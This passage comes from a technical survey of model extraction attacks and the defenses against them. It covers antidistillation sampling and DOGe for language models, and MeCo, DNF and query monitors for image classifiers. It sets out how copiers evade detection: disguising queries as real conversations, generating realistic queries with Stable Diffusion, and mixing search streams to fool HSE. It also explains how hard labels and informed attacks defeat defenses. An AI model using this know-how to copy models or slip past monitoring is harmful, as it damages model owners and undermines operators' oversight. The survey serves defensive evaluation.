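Retraining is least attractive for large language models, which are expensive to train and serve many purposes at once. Their answers can also be changed more freely than a classifier's single correct label, because the same solution can be explained in many ways. Some of these explanations may teach a student model less than others. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) groups the defenses by whether they inspect or modify the queries, the responses, or a suspect model after its training.

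Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and co-authors proposed in 2025, changes the responses. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Before each draw, the operator uses the two shifted proxies to raise the probability of tokens that would harm a student. Suppose the model gives "so" 0.60 and "because" 0.40, and the operator multiplies these by $e^{0.5}$ and $e^{1}$. After rescaling, they become 0.48 and 0.52, so the model now picks "because" slightly more often, but the reader still sees an ordinary sentence. Savani and co-authors developed the method for reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

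The copier of a language model sees only the chosen token, not the altered probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore expected the method to be more effective for classifiers, where the copier receives the whole distorted answer. But a language model spreads its probability over more than 50,000 tokens and is less often nearly certain, so there is more to distort.

DOGe, also from 2025, has the same aim but builds the defense into the model's weights. The model's owner trains part of it to write text that remains useful to readers but that a student model learns poorly from. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* groups DOGe with antidistillation sampling and Trace Rewriting, a 2026 method, because all three try to make responses less useful as training material.

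The choice between antidistillation sampling and DOGe is much the same as for image classifiers. With antidistillation sampling, the operator can set the strength for each account but has to run two proxies for every token, so a response of 2,000 tokens needs 4,000 extra passes through a small model. DOGe needs no proxies after training, but the operator would have to keep a second version of the model to spare a trusted customer from its effects.

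Detection is also harder when the copier can use real people's questions. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) measures how much this disguise reduces the copier's gains. With 3,000 openly mathematical questions, the copier improved a small student model by 10.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the copier instead took questions, half of them mathematical, from real conversations with ChatGPT, no detector caught the campaign, but the student gained only 2.2 points. Monitoring can therefore be useful even when it catches nobody, because avoiding it makes the queries less informative. The evidence is thin, with one student model, one benchmark and two runs, and the gains from disguised campaigns amounted to 4 to 18 problems out of 400.

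Real campaigns have been far larger. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a February 2026 disclosure by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about an extraction campaign with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, far fewer than the 50,000 queries after which Model-Guardian decides whether to close an account. Anthropic evidently connected the accounts to each other, which a test of single accounts would not do, but the copiers had received millions of answers by then.

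## Whether copiers' queries differ from ordinary ones

Defenses such as MeCo, DNF and InI can mislead a copier only where its queries look different from customers' images. Luan and colleagues expect such a difference because companies keep their training data private and a copier learns little about it from an API that returns only predictions. Wang and colleagues add that a data-free copier typically sends synthetic images from outside the training distribution.

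A company can keep its training data secret, but a copier can still collect similar data. For this reason, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, reject the assumption that copiers' queries differ from ordinary ones. They argue that current large models learn from vast amounts of diverse, public data, and that attackers may own equally broad datasets that suit the task. They train their own defense, an ensemble of models, against a simulated copier that queries it with altered copies of the training images.

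Their experiments are a weak test of this argument. Cheng and colleagues say that their Knockoff Nets copier used images similar to the training data, but the clone accuracies they give for undefended victims exactly match those in the EDM paper, where the copier sent pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. The argument is also more convincing for models that classify animals or vehicles, because photographs of these are easy to find, than for models that detect faults on one factory's production line, where similar pictures are hard to find.

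### What accurate answers give away

A clinic could pay a company to classify photographs of its patients' skin, save the answers for two years and then train its own model on them. All of its queries would be genuine customer queries, so no property of the images could reveal that the clinic would copy the model.

If a copier's images come from the same distribution as customers' images, the defended victim classifies the same share of both correctly, on average. A victim defended with MeCo has an accuracy of 94.17% on CIFAR-10, so a copier who sends 10,000 such images gets about 9,417 correct labels. This is 74 fewer than the 9,491 an undefended victim would have supplied. With DNF, which has an accuracy of 94.34%, the copier gets 57 fewer.

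The result extends to images that are merely similar. Let $P$ be the distribution of customers' images with their true labels, and $Q$ that of the copier's. The total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two, including the event that the victim is right:

$$\Pr_{Q}[\text{victim is right}]\;\ge\;a-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

At a distance of 0.1, the copier still gets at least 84% correct labels from a victim model with 94% accuracy. For a generator's meaningless images, the distance is close to 1 and the formula guarantees no minimum share of correct labels, so a defense can give misleading answers to those queries.

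This limit applies to every defense that treats all users alike, whether it changes the model's weights or its answers. An operator can avoid it only by treating some accounts differently or by giving worse answers to customers as well as copiers.

Label accuracy of about 94% doesn't determine how good the clone will be. A copier with 100 images gets about 94 correct labels and still can't train a good classifier from them. Even many ideal images may not be enough. In the ADS-C experiments, a copier had the victim's own CIFAR-10 training images, without labels, and its clone still scored 11 points below an undefended victim. If the 6% of wrong labels fall at random, a clone can average over them and become more accurate than its labels, but if they all concern one kind of picture, the clone will learn the mistake. The copier also has to pay for each query, so the attack makes commercial sense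 only if the answers are cheaper than labels from another source.

Accuracy also measures only whether the top class is right. A defense could get every top class right and still scramble the other probabilities, as the nasty teacher does. How much it can scramble them depends on how much distortion customers will accept. MeCo changes the probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images by an average $L_1$ distance of only 0.099. At most a tenth of the images can therefore change by 1.0 or more, and a copier with familiar images gets soft labels almost as good as an undefended victim's. The same experiments allowed P-poison and GRAD a distance of 1.0 on every image, so these two defenses can damage soft labels much more.

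Cheng and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between the queries and customers' images limits how far the clone's average loss can differ between the two. If the queries closely resemble customers' images, a clone that matches the victim on the queries must also nearly match it on customers' images. They also argue that pushing the copier's generator further from real images makes copying harder. Their result doesn't support this, because a larger distance allows a larger difference in loss but doesn't require one. DFME's clone, for example, reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using images that need not look like anything recognizable.

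### Real photographs against MeCo and DNF

Luan and colleagues tested both defenses against Knockoff Nets. The copier queried two victim models with photographs from Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects and animals. It sent 23,000 queries to a ResNet-50 that identifies the 200 bird species of CUB200, and 10,000 to a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image classifier, trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 clone for CUB200 and a ViT-Large clone for ImageNet200.

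| Defense | CUB200, soft labels | CUB200, hard labels | ImageNet200, soft labels | ImageNet200, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.49% | 31.29% | 73.35% | 63.57% |
| Random changes to the probabilities | 39.77% | 30.89% | 69.69% | 63.18% |
| P-poison | 24.94% | 30.69% | 65.53% | 63.09% |
| GRAD | 24.32% | 31.23% | 65.32% | 63.21% |
| MeCo | 51.32% | 29.42% | 69.93% | 63.31% |
| DNF | 15.32% | 16.01% | 56.03% | 48.95% |

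MeCo does very little against Knockoff Nets. With soft labels, it lowers the clone's accuracy by about four points on CUB200 and three on ImageNet200. Random changes to the probabilities work better on CUB200 and equally well on ImageNet200, whereas MeCo worked far better than random changes against DFME on CIFAR-10. Unlike DFME, Knockoff Nets uses no generator and estimates no gradients, so the difference suggests that much of MeCo's success against DFME came from spoiling the gradient estimates.

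Wang and colleagues say MeCo is weak against images close to the training data because defensive training makes the noise network change such images less. But most Caltech256 pictures don't show birds, so this explanation fits the CUB200 result only if the noise is small on real photographs in general.

MeCo appears more useful when combined with EDM, the ensemble whose members disagree on unfamiliar images. Cheng and colleagues report that, against Knockoff Nets, adding MeCo to EDM lowered the clone's accuracy from 68.50% to 59.18% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.16% to 35.71% on CIFAR-100.

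DNF is much stronger, with a drop of 40 points on CUB200. However, the query images in this test, though real, are still mostly unfamiliar to the victim, so the result supports DNF without showing that it works when copiers' queries resemble ordinary ones. ImageNet200 covers a wider range of subjects, closer to those in Caltech256. There, the clone of the DNF victim keeps 76% of the undefended clone's accuracy, compared with 28% on CUB200. The victims and clones also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. EMMA's tests provide a cleaner comparison because they changed the query images but kept the same victim. On the CIFAR tasks, the defense was again less effective against photographs that matched the task.

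A copier can also choose more carefully among unfamiliar pictures. ActiveThief, an attack from 2020, picks those the current clone is least certain about. On CUB200, choosing this way from the same collection hardly helped, raising the clone's accuracy from 55.49% to 57.85% without a defense and from 15.32% to 17.01% with DNF.

A copier with unlabelled photographs of the bird species in CUB200 would be a harder test for the defenses. The victim classifies 80.13% of the CUB200 test images correctly with DNF, 79.42% with MeCo and 81.18% without a defense, so in all three cases such a copier would get correct labels for about eight in ten of its photographs.

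The closest available experiment uses JBDA, which grows its queries from a few real examples. Against a VGG victim on CIFAR-10, Luan and colleagues found these clone accuracies:

| Defense | JBDA, soft labels | JBDA, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.63% | 49.88% |
| P-poison | 42.54% | 48.51% |
| MeCo | 50.02% | 48.24% |
| DNF | 40.60% | 44.20% |

With hard labels, MeCo's reduction of 1.6 points is smaller than the variation between runs. DNF's reduction is 16 points with soft labels but less than 6 with hard ones, which suggests that it distorts the probabilities near the training data more than it changes the top class. The accuracy limit allows this kind of distortion. Luan and colleagues describe the attack as using in-distribution data, but only the starting images are clearly in-distribution, because each round of JBDA alters every pixel. The undefended clone also performs poorly,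 so the test is weak evidence about a copier with thousands of real photographs.

### Queries from pretrained image generators

Copiers may no longer need a photograph collection to send realistic pictures. They could instead use a *latent diffusion model*, an image generator trained on a huge number of pictures to turn a compact block of numbers, called a latent, into a realistic image. Many such models also accept a written description. DFME has to train its generator during the attack, whereas anyone can download or rent a latent diffusion model that is already trained.

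In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the copier asks Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and trains the clone on the resulting pictures with the class names as labels. The copier queries the victim only after this training, sending some of the pictures once each, and then continues training the clone on the hard labels that come back.

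Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.92% accuracy, the clone reached 80.6% without any queries, 81.51% with 5,000, and 87.86% with 200,000. The first 5,000 queries therefore added less than one percentage point. DFME, by comparison, used 20 million queries.

The other CIFAR-10 results should be compared with the 80.6% that a person who knows the ten class names can reach without querying the victim. MeCo and DNF hold a ResNet-18 clone to little more than 50% under DFME, but no defense can prevent someone from training a model without queries. The victim has more to protect on CIFAR-100, where its answers raised the model's accuracy by about 15 points, from 45.5% without queries to 60.51% with 150,000.

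*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, January 2026) uses the victim's answers to decide which pictures to generate. It searches the latents of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. DFME's generator starts from random weights, which Thesia and Suthar argue wastes thousands of queries on noise.

Each latent contains $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ numbers, too many to search directly. DiMEx therefore searches over a much shorter vector $\theta$ and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $A$ to get a latent $z=A\theta$. It looks for images that the victim model classifies with high uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the model's output.

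1. A statistical model predicts the entropy for untried values of $\theta$ from the results so far, and the copier picks a promising value.
2. The copier computes $z=A\theta$ and makes several slightly altered versions of it.
3. Stable Diffusion turns these latents into pictures, and the copier sends them to the victim.
4. The copier stores the pictures and answers for training the clone, and updates the statistical model with the entropy of the answer.

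Pictures with high entropy probably lie near a boundary between classes, and the altered versions help the clone learn where the boundary runs.

This description doesn't work for hard labels, because an answer that contains only the top class always has zero entropy, so the search has nothing to maximize. Thesia and Suthar nevertheless report hard-label results and don't explain what guides the search in that case.

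They measure agreement, the share of inputs on which the clone gives the same class as the victim. These are their hard-label figures for three of the five datasets:

| Dataset | Queries | DiMEx | DFME | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2,000 | 52.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| SVHN | 10,000 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 41.5% | 25.1% | 35.4% |
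| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 68.9% | 62.3% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 83.1% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 45.0% | 18.0% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 59.4% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

At 2,000 queries, DiMEx leads on every dataset, and soft labels raise its CIFAR-10 result to 58.3%. By 100,000 queries, DFME has overtaken it on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Realistic pictures therefore mostly reduce the number of queries needed, except on CIFAR-100, where DiMEx stays ahead.

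The figures for DFME are hard to believe. Shi and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 hard-label queries and got a clone with about 10.5% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The original attack needs soft labels and millions of queries. Starting the clone from pretrained weights might explain part of the difference, but DiMEx's advantage needs an independent test.

### Defenses against realistic queries

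Thesia and Suthar tested the DiMEx attack on CIFAR-10 against two older detectors and one of their own. Without a defense, the attack's success rate was 84.9%. A nearest-neighbour filter lowered it to 68.2%. PRADA, which flags users when the distances between their queries don't follow a bell curve, lowered it to 61.2%. Their own detector, Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, lowered it to 21.6% but reduced accuracy for customers by 1.4 points. They don't define the success rate, and 84.9% matches none of the agreement figures they give for DiMEx on CIFAR-10.

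HSE compares the victim's answer with those of several smaller models and tracks how a user's queries move through the victim's internal features from one query to the next. Each step is $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$, where $h_t$ contains the features of query $t$. HSE averages the cosine between consecutive steps and flags a user whose steps keep pointing the same way. Thesia and Suthar expect an average near 0 for a customer's unrelated images, but it should be about −0.5, because an unusual image produces a large step out and then a large step back. This error helps the defense, because customers and copiers are further apart than Thesia and Suthar assume.

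A copier could disguise the pattern by running several searches at once and mixing their queries. The attack by Shi and colleagues has no such pattern, because the copier makes all the pictures beforehand and can send them in any order.

Thesia and Suthar conclude that their attack, DiMEx, makes traditional defenses that rely on unfamiliar inputs obsolete. They didn't test it against MeCo, ACT, DNF or MISLEADER, so their results don't support that conclusion for training-time defenses. There are still good reasons to expect these defenses to struggle against DiMEx. It estimates no gradients, so MeCo's noise can't disrupt them, and MeCo was already weak against Knockoff Nets, which uses real photographs.

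DNF might even help a copier's search. Its added exits return only confident answers, so uncertain ones must come from the original classifier at the end of the network, which is apparently unchanged. A soft-label copier who looks for high-entropy answers would therefore tend to find the pictures that DNF answers most accurately, even without knowing that DNF is in use.

### Whether "data-free" still describes these attacks

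Thesia and Suthar call DiMEx data-free because the copier has neither the training data nor a similar dataset. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* defines a data-free attack as one in which the copier knows nothing about the training data and refines synthetic queries using the victim's answers. DiMEx fits this definition too. The attack by Shi and colleagues fits less well, because the class names reveal what the training data shows and the copier generates the pictures before the first query. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes data-free attackers as having no access to real data and training a generator themselves. Neither attack fits that description, because both use Stable Diffusion, which has already been trained on real pictures.

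*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) argues that researchers should consider the availability of pretrained models when they judge how strong an attack is. It notes that earlier work had not discussed whether such models are part of the attacker's knowledge, and that papers often don't say whether the clone was pretrained. The clone in the Knockoff Nets results above presumably got much of its ability from pretraining, since ten thousand photographs are far too few to train a ViT-Large network from scratch to 73% accuracy.

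How closely a copier's queries resemble customers' images matters more to a defender than whether the copier owns any photographs. Copiers used to need real photographs to send realistic queries, but a copier with no pictures of trucks can now make convincing ones with a good image generator such as Stable Diffusion.

Generators will not be equally useful for every task, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* also points out. Thesia and Suthar mention medical and industrial imaging as fields where copiers can't find suitable public data, but they tested DiMEx on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, all common in public photographs. A general-purpose generator may produce poor X-rays, and a defense that relies on copiers' queries being unfamiliar has a better chance of working in such fields.

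## Whether the defenses survive label-only and informed attackers

Attackers can weaken a defense without sending more natural images. If the defense distorts the probabilities, they can train on the top label alone. Attackers who have read the paper describing the defense can also work out what the protection depends on and look for a way around it. The MeCo and DNF experiments include both kinds of attacker.

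### Two label-only attacks on the same victim

Wang and colleagues ran two label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 victim protected by MeCo. When the copier used DFME but kept only the top class of each answer, the ResNet-18 clone reached 41.23% accuracy. The clone reached 76.86% with DFMS-HL, which Sanyal and colleagues designed for hard labels. MeCo lowered the accuracy of the DFMS-HL clone by only about eight points, from 84.67% with an undefended victim.

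The 41.23% is weak evidence for MeCo, because DFME needs probabilities to estimate gradients and would struggle with hard labels even against an undefended victim. Wang and colleagues compare the result with the 87.36% DFME reached against an undefended victim with soft labels, so the 46-point drop combines the effects of adding MeCo and removing the probabilities. They attribute the drop to the generator's images lying near class boundaries, where a little noise changes the label. That may contribute, but separating the two effects would require running DFME with only labels against the undefended victim.

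Luan and colleagues later used DFMS-HL to test DNF. These are the clone accuracies:

| Dataset | Clone architecture | No defense | MeCo | DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.67% | 76.86% | 76.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 79.28% | 71.22% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 68.87% | 62.33% | 61.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 72.57% | 59.30% | 52.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 62.71% | 55.32% | 48.41% |
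| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet121 | 63.58% | 56.80% | 49.72% |

Each figure is an average over five runs, which typically varied by one to two points, so DNF and MeCo are indistinguishable for a ResNet-18 clone on CIFAR-10. Both clearly have some effect, and they do better than P-poison and GRAD, which alter only the returned probabilities and left the same clone at 84.06% and 84.28%, barely below the undefended figure. On CIFAR-100, every clone scores six to seven points lower under DNF than under MeCo.

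These results also matter to an operator who returns probabilities, because a copier can discard the probabilities. The best DFME clone on CIFAR-10 reached 61.38% against MeCo and 53.91% against DNF. A copier who keeps only the top class and switches to DFMS-HL gets about 77% against either defense. The best clone of the undefended victim in these experiments reached 87.36%, so the protection shrinks from 26 points to 10.5 for MeCo and from 33 points to 11 for DNF.

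The change is larger on CIFAR-100. DFME's best clone of the DNF victim reached 18.03% with soft labels, while DFMS-HL reached 52.98% with hard labels. But the attacker in the CIFAR-100 test probably had some real photographs. Its clone of the undefended victim reached 72.57%, which is close to what Sanyal and colleagues reached with real photographs as reference pictures and far above what they reached with drawn shapes. An attacker without real photographs would presumably do much worse.

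### Why hard labels weaken the defenses

Keeping only the top class of each answer removes any distortion that doesn't change which class ranks first. Suppose the victim would give a photograph 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for frog, and the defense changes these to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. A soft-label copier trains on the wrong probabilities, but a hard-label copier gets "cat" either way.

How much distortion a label can withstand depends on the gap between the two highest probabilities. Write $V_{(1)}(x)$ and $V_{(2)}(x)$ for these and $\tilde y$ for the returned answer. The top class can't change as long as

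$$\|\tilde y-V(x)\|_1 < V_{(1)}(x)-V_{(2)}(x)$$

In the example, the gap is 0.45 and the distortion has an $L_1$ distance of 0.40. On CIFAR-10 test images, MeCo's average distance is only 0.099, so it can seldom change a confident label. The formula may also explain why both defenses lower the ResNet-18 clone's accuracy more on CIFAR-100. With a hundred classes, the victim is usually less certain, so a smaller distortion is enough to change the label.

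DFMS-HL also takes its gradients from the clone, so neither MeCo's noise nor DNF's abrupt changes between exits can distort them. Its queries roughly resemble images, which may further weaken both defenses. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Measuring how often each defense changed the top class on DFMS-HL's own queries would help.

Even frequent label changes do limited damage if they are random. Suppose the victim returns the right class with probability $1-\rho$ and otherwise picks one of the other $K-1$ classes at random. The right class remains the most common answer as long as

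$$\rho<\frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes, the operator could return wrong labels almost 90% of the time and a copier with enough queries could still find the right ones. To mislead a hard-label copier permanently, a defense has to push an image consistently towards the same wrong class.

DNF seems able to do this for some unfamiliar photographs. In the Knockoff Nets test on CUB200, discarding the probabilities raised the accuracy of a ResNet-34 clone from 5.27% to 10.91% and that of a VGG19 clone from 8.21% to 12.98%. No clone exceeded 16.01%, though, so hard labels don't defeat DNF in every setting. This attacker chose its queries in advance, whereas DFMS-HL adapts its queries as the clone improves.

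### The informed attackers in the two papers

Wang and colleagues also tested a copier who knows how MeCo works. This copier trains a second noise network and adds its noise to each image before sending it. Under DFME, this lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 clone from 51.68% to 25.79%, a MobileNetV2 clone from 46.53% to 20.18% and a DenseNet121 clone from 61.38% to 22.32%. They explain that the copier's own noise turns the task into learning a random function, which is harder.

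This shows that adding more noise is a poor way to attack MeCo, but not that MeCo resists informed attackers. A copier who knows about a defense can ignore that knowledge, so the best informed attack is at least as good as the best uninformed one. DFMS-HL, an uninformed attack, already reaches 76.86% against the same victim, about three times the accuracy of the clone that was meant to be adaptive.

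Luan and colleagues tried two informed attackers against DNF, and both did better than the plain DFME copier, which reached 53.91% on CIFAR-10. One added DNF's entropy term to the clone's training loss and reached 57.62%. The other also built the clone with the same early exits as the victim and reached 59.07%. Knowing the defense therefore added about four to five points. Luan and colleagues conclude that DNF remains effective, which is fair for these two attacks.

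However, neither attack targets the weakest part of DNF. The entropy term controls where images leave the victim, and copying it into the clone's loss doesn't help the attacker identify which answers are misleading. Both attackers also keep DFME's method of estimating gradients, which DNF disrupts. Both clones score well below the 76.51% that DFMS-HL reaches without any knowledge of the defense.

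A more direct attack would sort the answers by confidence, since DNF's early exits return only confident ones. The default CIFAR-10 thresholds are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. An attacker needs to know only the lowest, although Luan and colleagues argue that using several values makes it hard to guess them all. They recommend searching for thresholds between 0.85 and 1, so an attacker who has read this can assume that an answer with a top probability below 0.85 comes from the original classifier at the last exit.

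The copier could give these answers more weight in training, or train the generator to produce images that receive them. But such images are by definition ones the victim classifies with low confidence, and a clone also needs clear examples. Luan and colleagues didn't test this attack. An operator could defend against it by rounding the probabilities or returning only the top class, but the second option would let the copier use DFMS-HL, which works with hard labels.

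### Repeating the same query

MeCo draws fresh noise for every query, so a copier can send the same image several times and average the answers. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Let $b$ be the constant part of the error in one class's probability and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random part. If the random errors are independent, the average of $n$ answers, $\bar y_n$, has a mean squared error of

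$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar y_n-V(x))^2\big]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The random part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the constant part stays the same. Suppose the victim would give an image a 0.70 probability of being a cat without noise, but MeCo's answers average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Answers averaged | Random error | Constant error | Typical total error |
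|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first few repeats of a query help, but going beyond 25 adds almost no benefit. Each repeat uses another query, so an attacker with 20 million queries who collects 25 answers per image can label only 800,000 different images.

A hard-label copier can take a majority vote over repeated answers instead. If an image gets the right class 60% of the time and one particular wrong class otherwise, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. Voting makes the error worse when the wrong class is returned more often than the right one. If the right class is returned 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right only 15% of the time.

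Repeating queries is probably a poor use of the query budget when training the clone. The clone already averages over similar images as it learns, and a new image provides another noisy answer while also showing the clone something it hasn't seen. Repeats should matter more for DFME's gradient estimates, but a copier can avoid those estimates by using an attack like DFMS-HL.

The copier could also send each image twice to estimate how familiar the victim is with it. MeCo's noise is supposed to change the answer little for familiar images and a lot for unfamiliar ones, so the better MeCo works, the more the difference between the two answers would reveal. The copier could then discard images with unstable answers and train the generator to make more of the stable ones.

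An operator could compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that repeating an identical query returns the same answer and reveals nothing new. The copier could still average over slightly altered versions of the image, as Kariyappa and colleagues did against their own ensemble defense, EDM. Giving all similar images the same noise would hinder this averaging too, but it would leave DFME's gradient estimates almost intact, because neighbouring queries would share the noise. The operator therefore has to choose between hindering this averaging and hindering gradient estimates.

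Whether repeating queries helps an attacker against DNF depends on how the operator deploys the defense. The main text describes a network without random noise at query time, so the same image always gets the same answer and repeating a query is pointless. The testing algorithm in the appendix, however, draws new random numbers, so changes in the answer could reveal that an image lies close to a threshold. Averaging the answers would still not remove any misleading answer that an exit gives consistently.

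Luan and colleagues report no test with repeated queries, and neither do Wang and colleagues among the adaptive attacks in their main text. To measure how much repetition matters, the defender could take a sample of the copier's images, average a hundred answers for each, and compare the result with the victim's answer without noise. Any remaining difference would be mostly constant error, which is the part of the protection that repeated queries don't remove.

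### The record of randomized defenses against adversarial examples

Similarly, some defenses against adversarial examples randomly altered the input or the network, and they appeared strong because the attacks used to test them followed misleading gradients. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated several of these defenses by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

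The tests of MeCo against DFME have the same weakness, since they test noise against an attack that depends on accurate gradients. DFMS-HL gets its gradients from the clone, just as attackers in the older field got around spoiled gradients by crafting adversarial examples on a substitute model. For a ResNet-18 clone on CIFAR-10, MeCo's protection shrinks from 36 points under DFME to eight under DFMS-HL, though the change from soft to hard labels may account for some of the drop.

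Some differences also favour the defender against extraction. Researchers testing adversarial examples often have the victim's weights, so they can average as many gradients as they like without using up queries. They also need only one alteration that fools the model on a given image, while a copier needs useful answers across the whole task. The history is therefore a good reason to demand stronger tests of MeCo, but it doesn't show how MeCo would do in them.

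### Attacks that restore the original answers

An informed copier may also try to undo the distortion. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presented the restoring network that undid most of P-poison's protection on Caltech256 in tests by Tang and colleagues. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* has the same aim and targets defenses that disrupt query results before returning them.

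Restoration works well when the distortion follows a rule that maps each original answer to the returned one. A copier can apply a similar rule to another model's answers and train a network to recover the originals from the distorted versions. P-poison follows such a rule because it starts from the victim's normal answer and alters it within a set limit.

MeCo and DNF give a restoring network less information to work from. Suppose MeCo's noise changes the probability of cat from 0.70 to 0.60 for one image and from 0.50 to 0.60 for another. A restoring network that receives only the answers can't tell them apart. If it also receives the images, it has to predict how the victim would classify each of them without noise, which is the function the copier is trying to learn. Likewise, when a DNF victim returns 0.93 for frog from its earliest exit, that answer may reveal very little about what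 the full network would have returned, because the later layers never processed the image.

D-DAE therefore threatens output perturbation more directly than it threatens these two defenses. A copier could still try part of the method against DNF by building a DNF victim from public data, recording which exit produced each answer, and training a classifier to recognize answers from early exits. Luan and colleagues don't test D-DAE, and the main text of Wang and colleagues doesn't mention it, so the published tests don't show how well either defense would withstand it.

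### MetaDFME and other newer data-free attacks

Newer data-free attacks have followed DFMS-HL in avoiding gradient estimates. MetaDFME, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses two clones and looks for images on which they disagree. If the clones give an image different top classes, at least one must differ from the victim's, so the victim's label will correct at least one clone. The copier can find such images without sending any queries. The generator learns to increase the standard deviation between the two clones' class probabilities, averaged over its images, and to spread the images evenly over the classes. If one clone gives an image 0.90 for cat and the other gives it 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.30. It would be zero if they agreed.

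Each round of the attack has these steps.

1. The copier makes a temporary copy of the generator and trains it for two steps to increase the clones' disagreement.
2. The copier moves the original generator's weights, $\theta_G$, part of the way towards those of the temporary copy, $\hat\theta_G$, using $\theta_G\leftarrow\theta_G+\epsilon(\hat\theta_G-\theta_G)$, where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the move.
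3. The temporary copy produces images, and the victim returns their hard labels.
4. Both clones train on these labels and on a sample of stored answers from earlier rounds.

The original generator keeps what images from different rounds have in common, while the temporary copy adapts to the current clones. This reduces the changes in the queries that cause clone accuracy to fluctuate. Nguyen and colleagues compared MetaDFME with DisGUIDE, an earlier attack that also uses hard labels and disagreement between clones, and with DFME, which received soft labels and about two to three times as many queries.

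| Victim's task | Victim accuracy | DFME | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.06% | 55.77% | 79.96% | 90.26% |
| SVHN | 96.48% | 86.25% | 95.40% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.55% | 59.09% | 81.82% | 85.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.28% | 24.26% | 50.21% | 56.42% |

The two hard-label attacks on the CIFAR tasks had a budget of 10 million queries. MetaDFME's CIFAR-10 clone reached about 75% after roughly 2 million. All these victims were undefended, so the published experiments do not test MetaDFME against MeCo, DNF or any other training-time defense.

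The success of DFMS-HL suggests that MetaDFME would also do fairly well against MeCo and DNF, since it needs no probabilities or gradients from the victim. But its generator has no reference pictures, so its queries may look less natural than those of DFMS-HL, which would give the defenses a better chance to mislead it. If a test showed that the defenses lowered the accuracy of MetaDFME's clones by only a few points, they would probably be weak against DFMS-HL because it doesn't estimate gradients. A much larger drop would suggest that natural-looking queries matter more.

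If MeCo keeps returning random labels for some unfamiliar images, the predictions of MetaDFME's clones may continue to differ on them, and its generator could waste queries on images that have no stable label.

### How far the published figures can be compared

Luan and colleagues' hard-label figures, except those for DNF, are again identical to Wang and colleagues', including the variation between runs. The stated query budgets differ. Wang and colleagues gave the DFMS-HL copier 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100. Luan and colleagues state 20 million and 200 million for data-free attacks and give no separate budgets for hard labels.

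If the new DNF runs used the larger budgets, the copier attacking DNF had 2.5 times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and 20 times as many on CIFAR-100, so the comparison understates DNF's protection. The papers share an author, so more likely they used the same budgets for DFMS-HL and the later paper did not say so. Repeating the DNF runs with a stated budget would settle the question.

Small differences between results within a paper deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues report 17.95% accuracy for a DenseNet121 clone under MAZE with MeCo in one table and 16.31% in another. Luan and colleagues report both 53.91% and 52.88% for what appears to be the same DNF setting.

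Differences between research groups are much larger. Wang and colleagues report that DFME copies an undefended CIFAR-10 victim to 87.36%, while Nguyen and colleagues got 59.09% using the same types of victim and clone and 50% more queries. This 28-point gap is almost as large as the protection MeCo and DNF appear to provide against DFME.

Preprocessing may explain part of it. The generator produces pixel values between −1 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues report that the DisGUIDE experiments scaled the victim's training data to the same range, which gives the copier information that a real API may not reveal. They left the data unscaled in all their own experiments. If other groups scaled the data as DisGUIDE did, their undefended clones may be more accurate than a real copier's would be.

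The clone's accuracy also depends on when the attack stops. In one DisGUIDE run on CIFAR-10, the clone was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. An experimenter can use the victim's test set to select the best version of the clone, but a data-free attacker can't. Nguyen and colleagues report the accuracy when the budget runs out. Luan and colleagues don't say whether they use the final clone or the best one.

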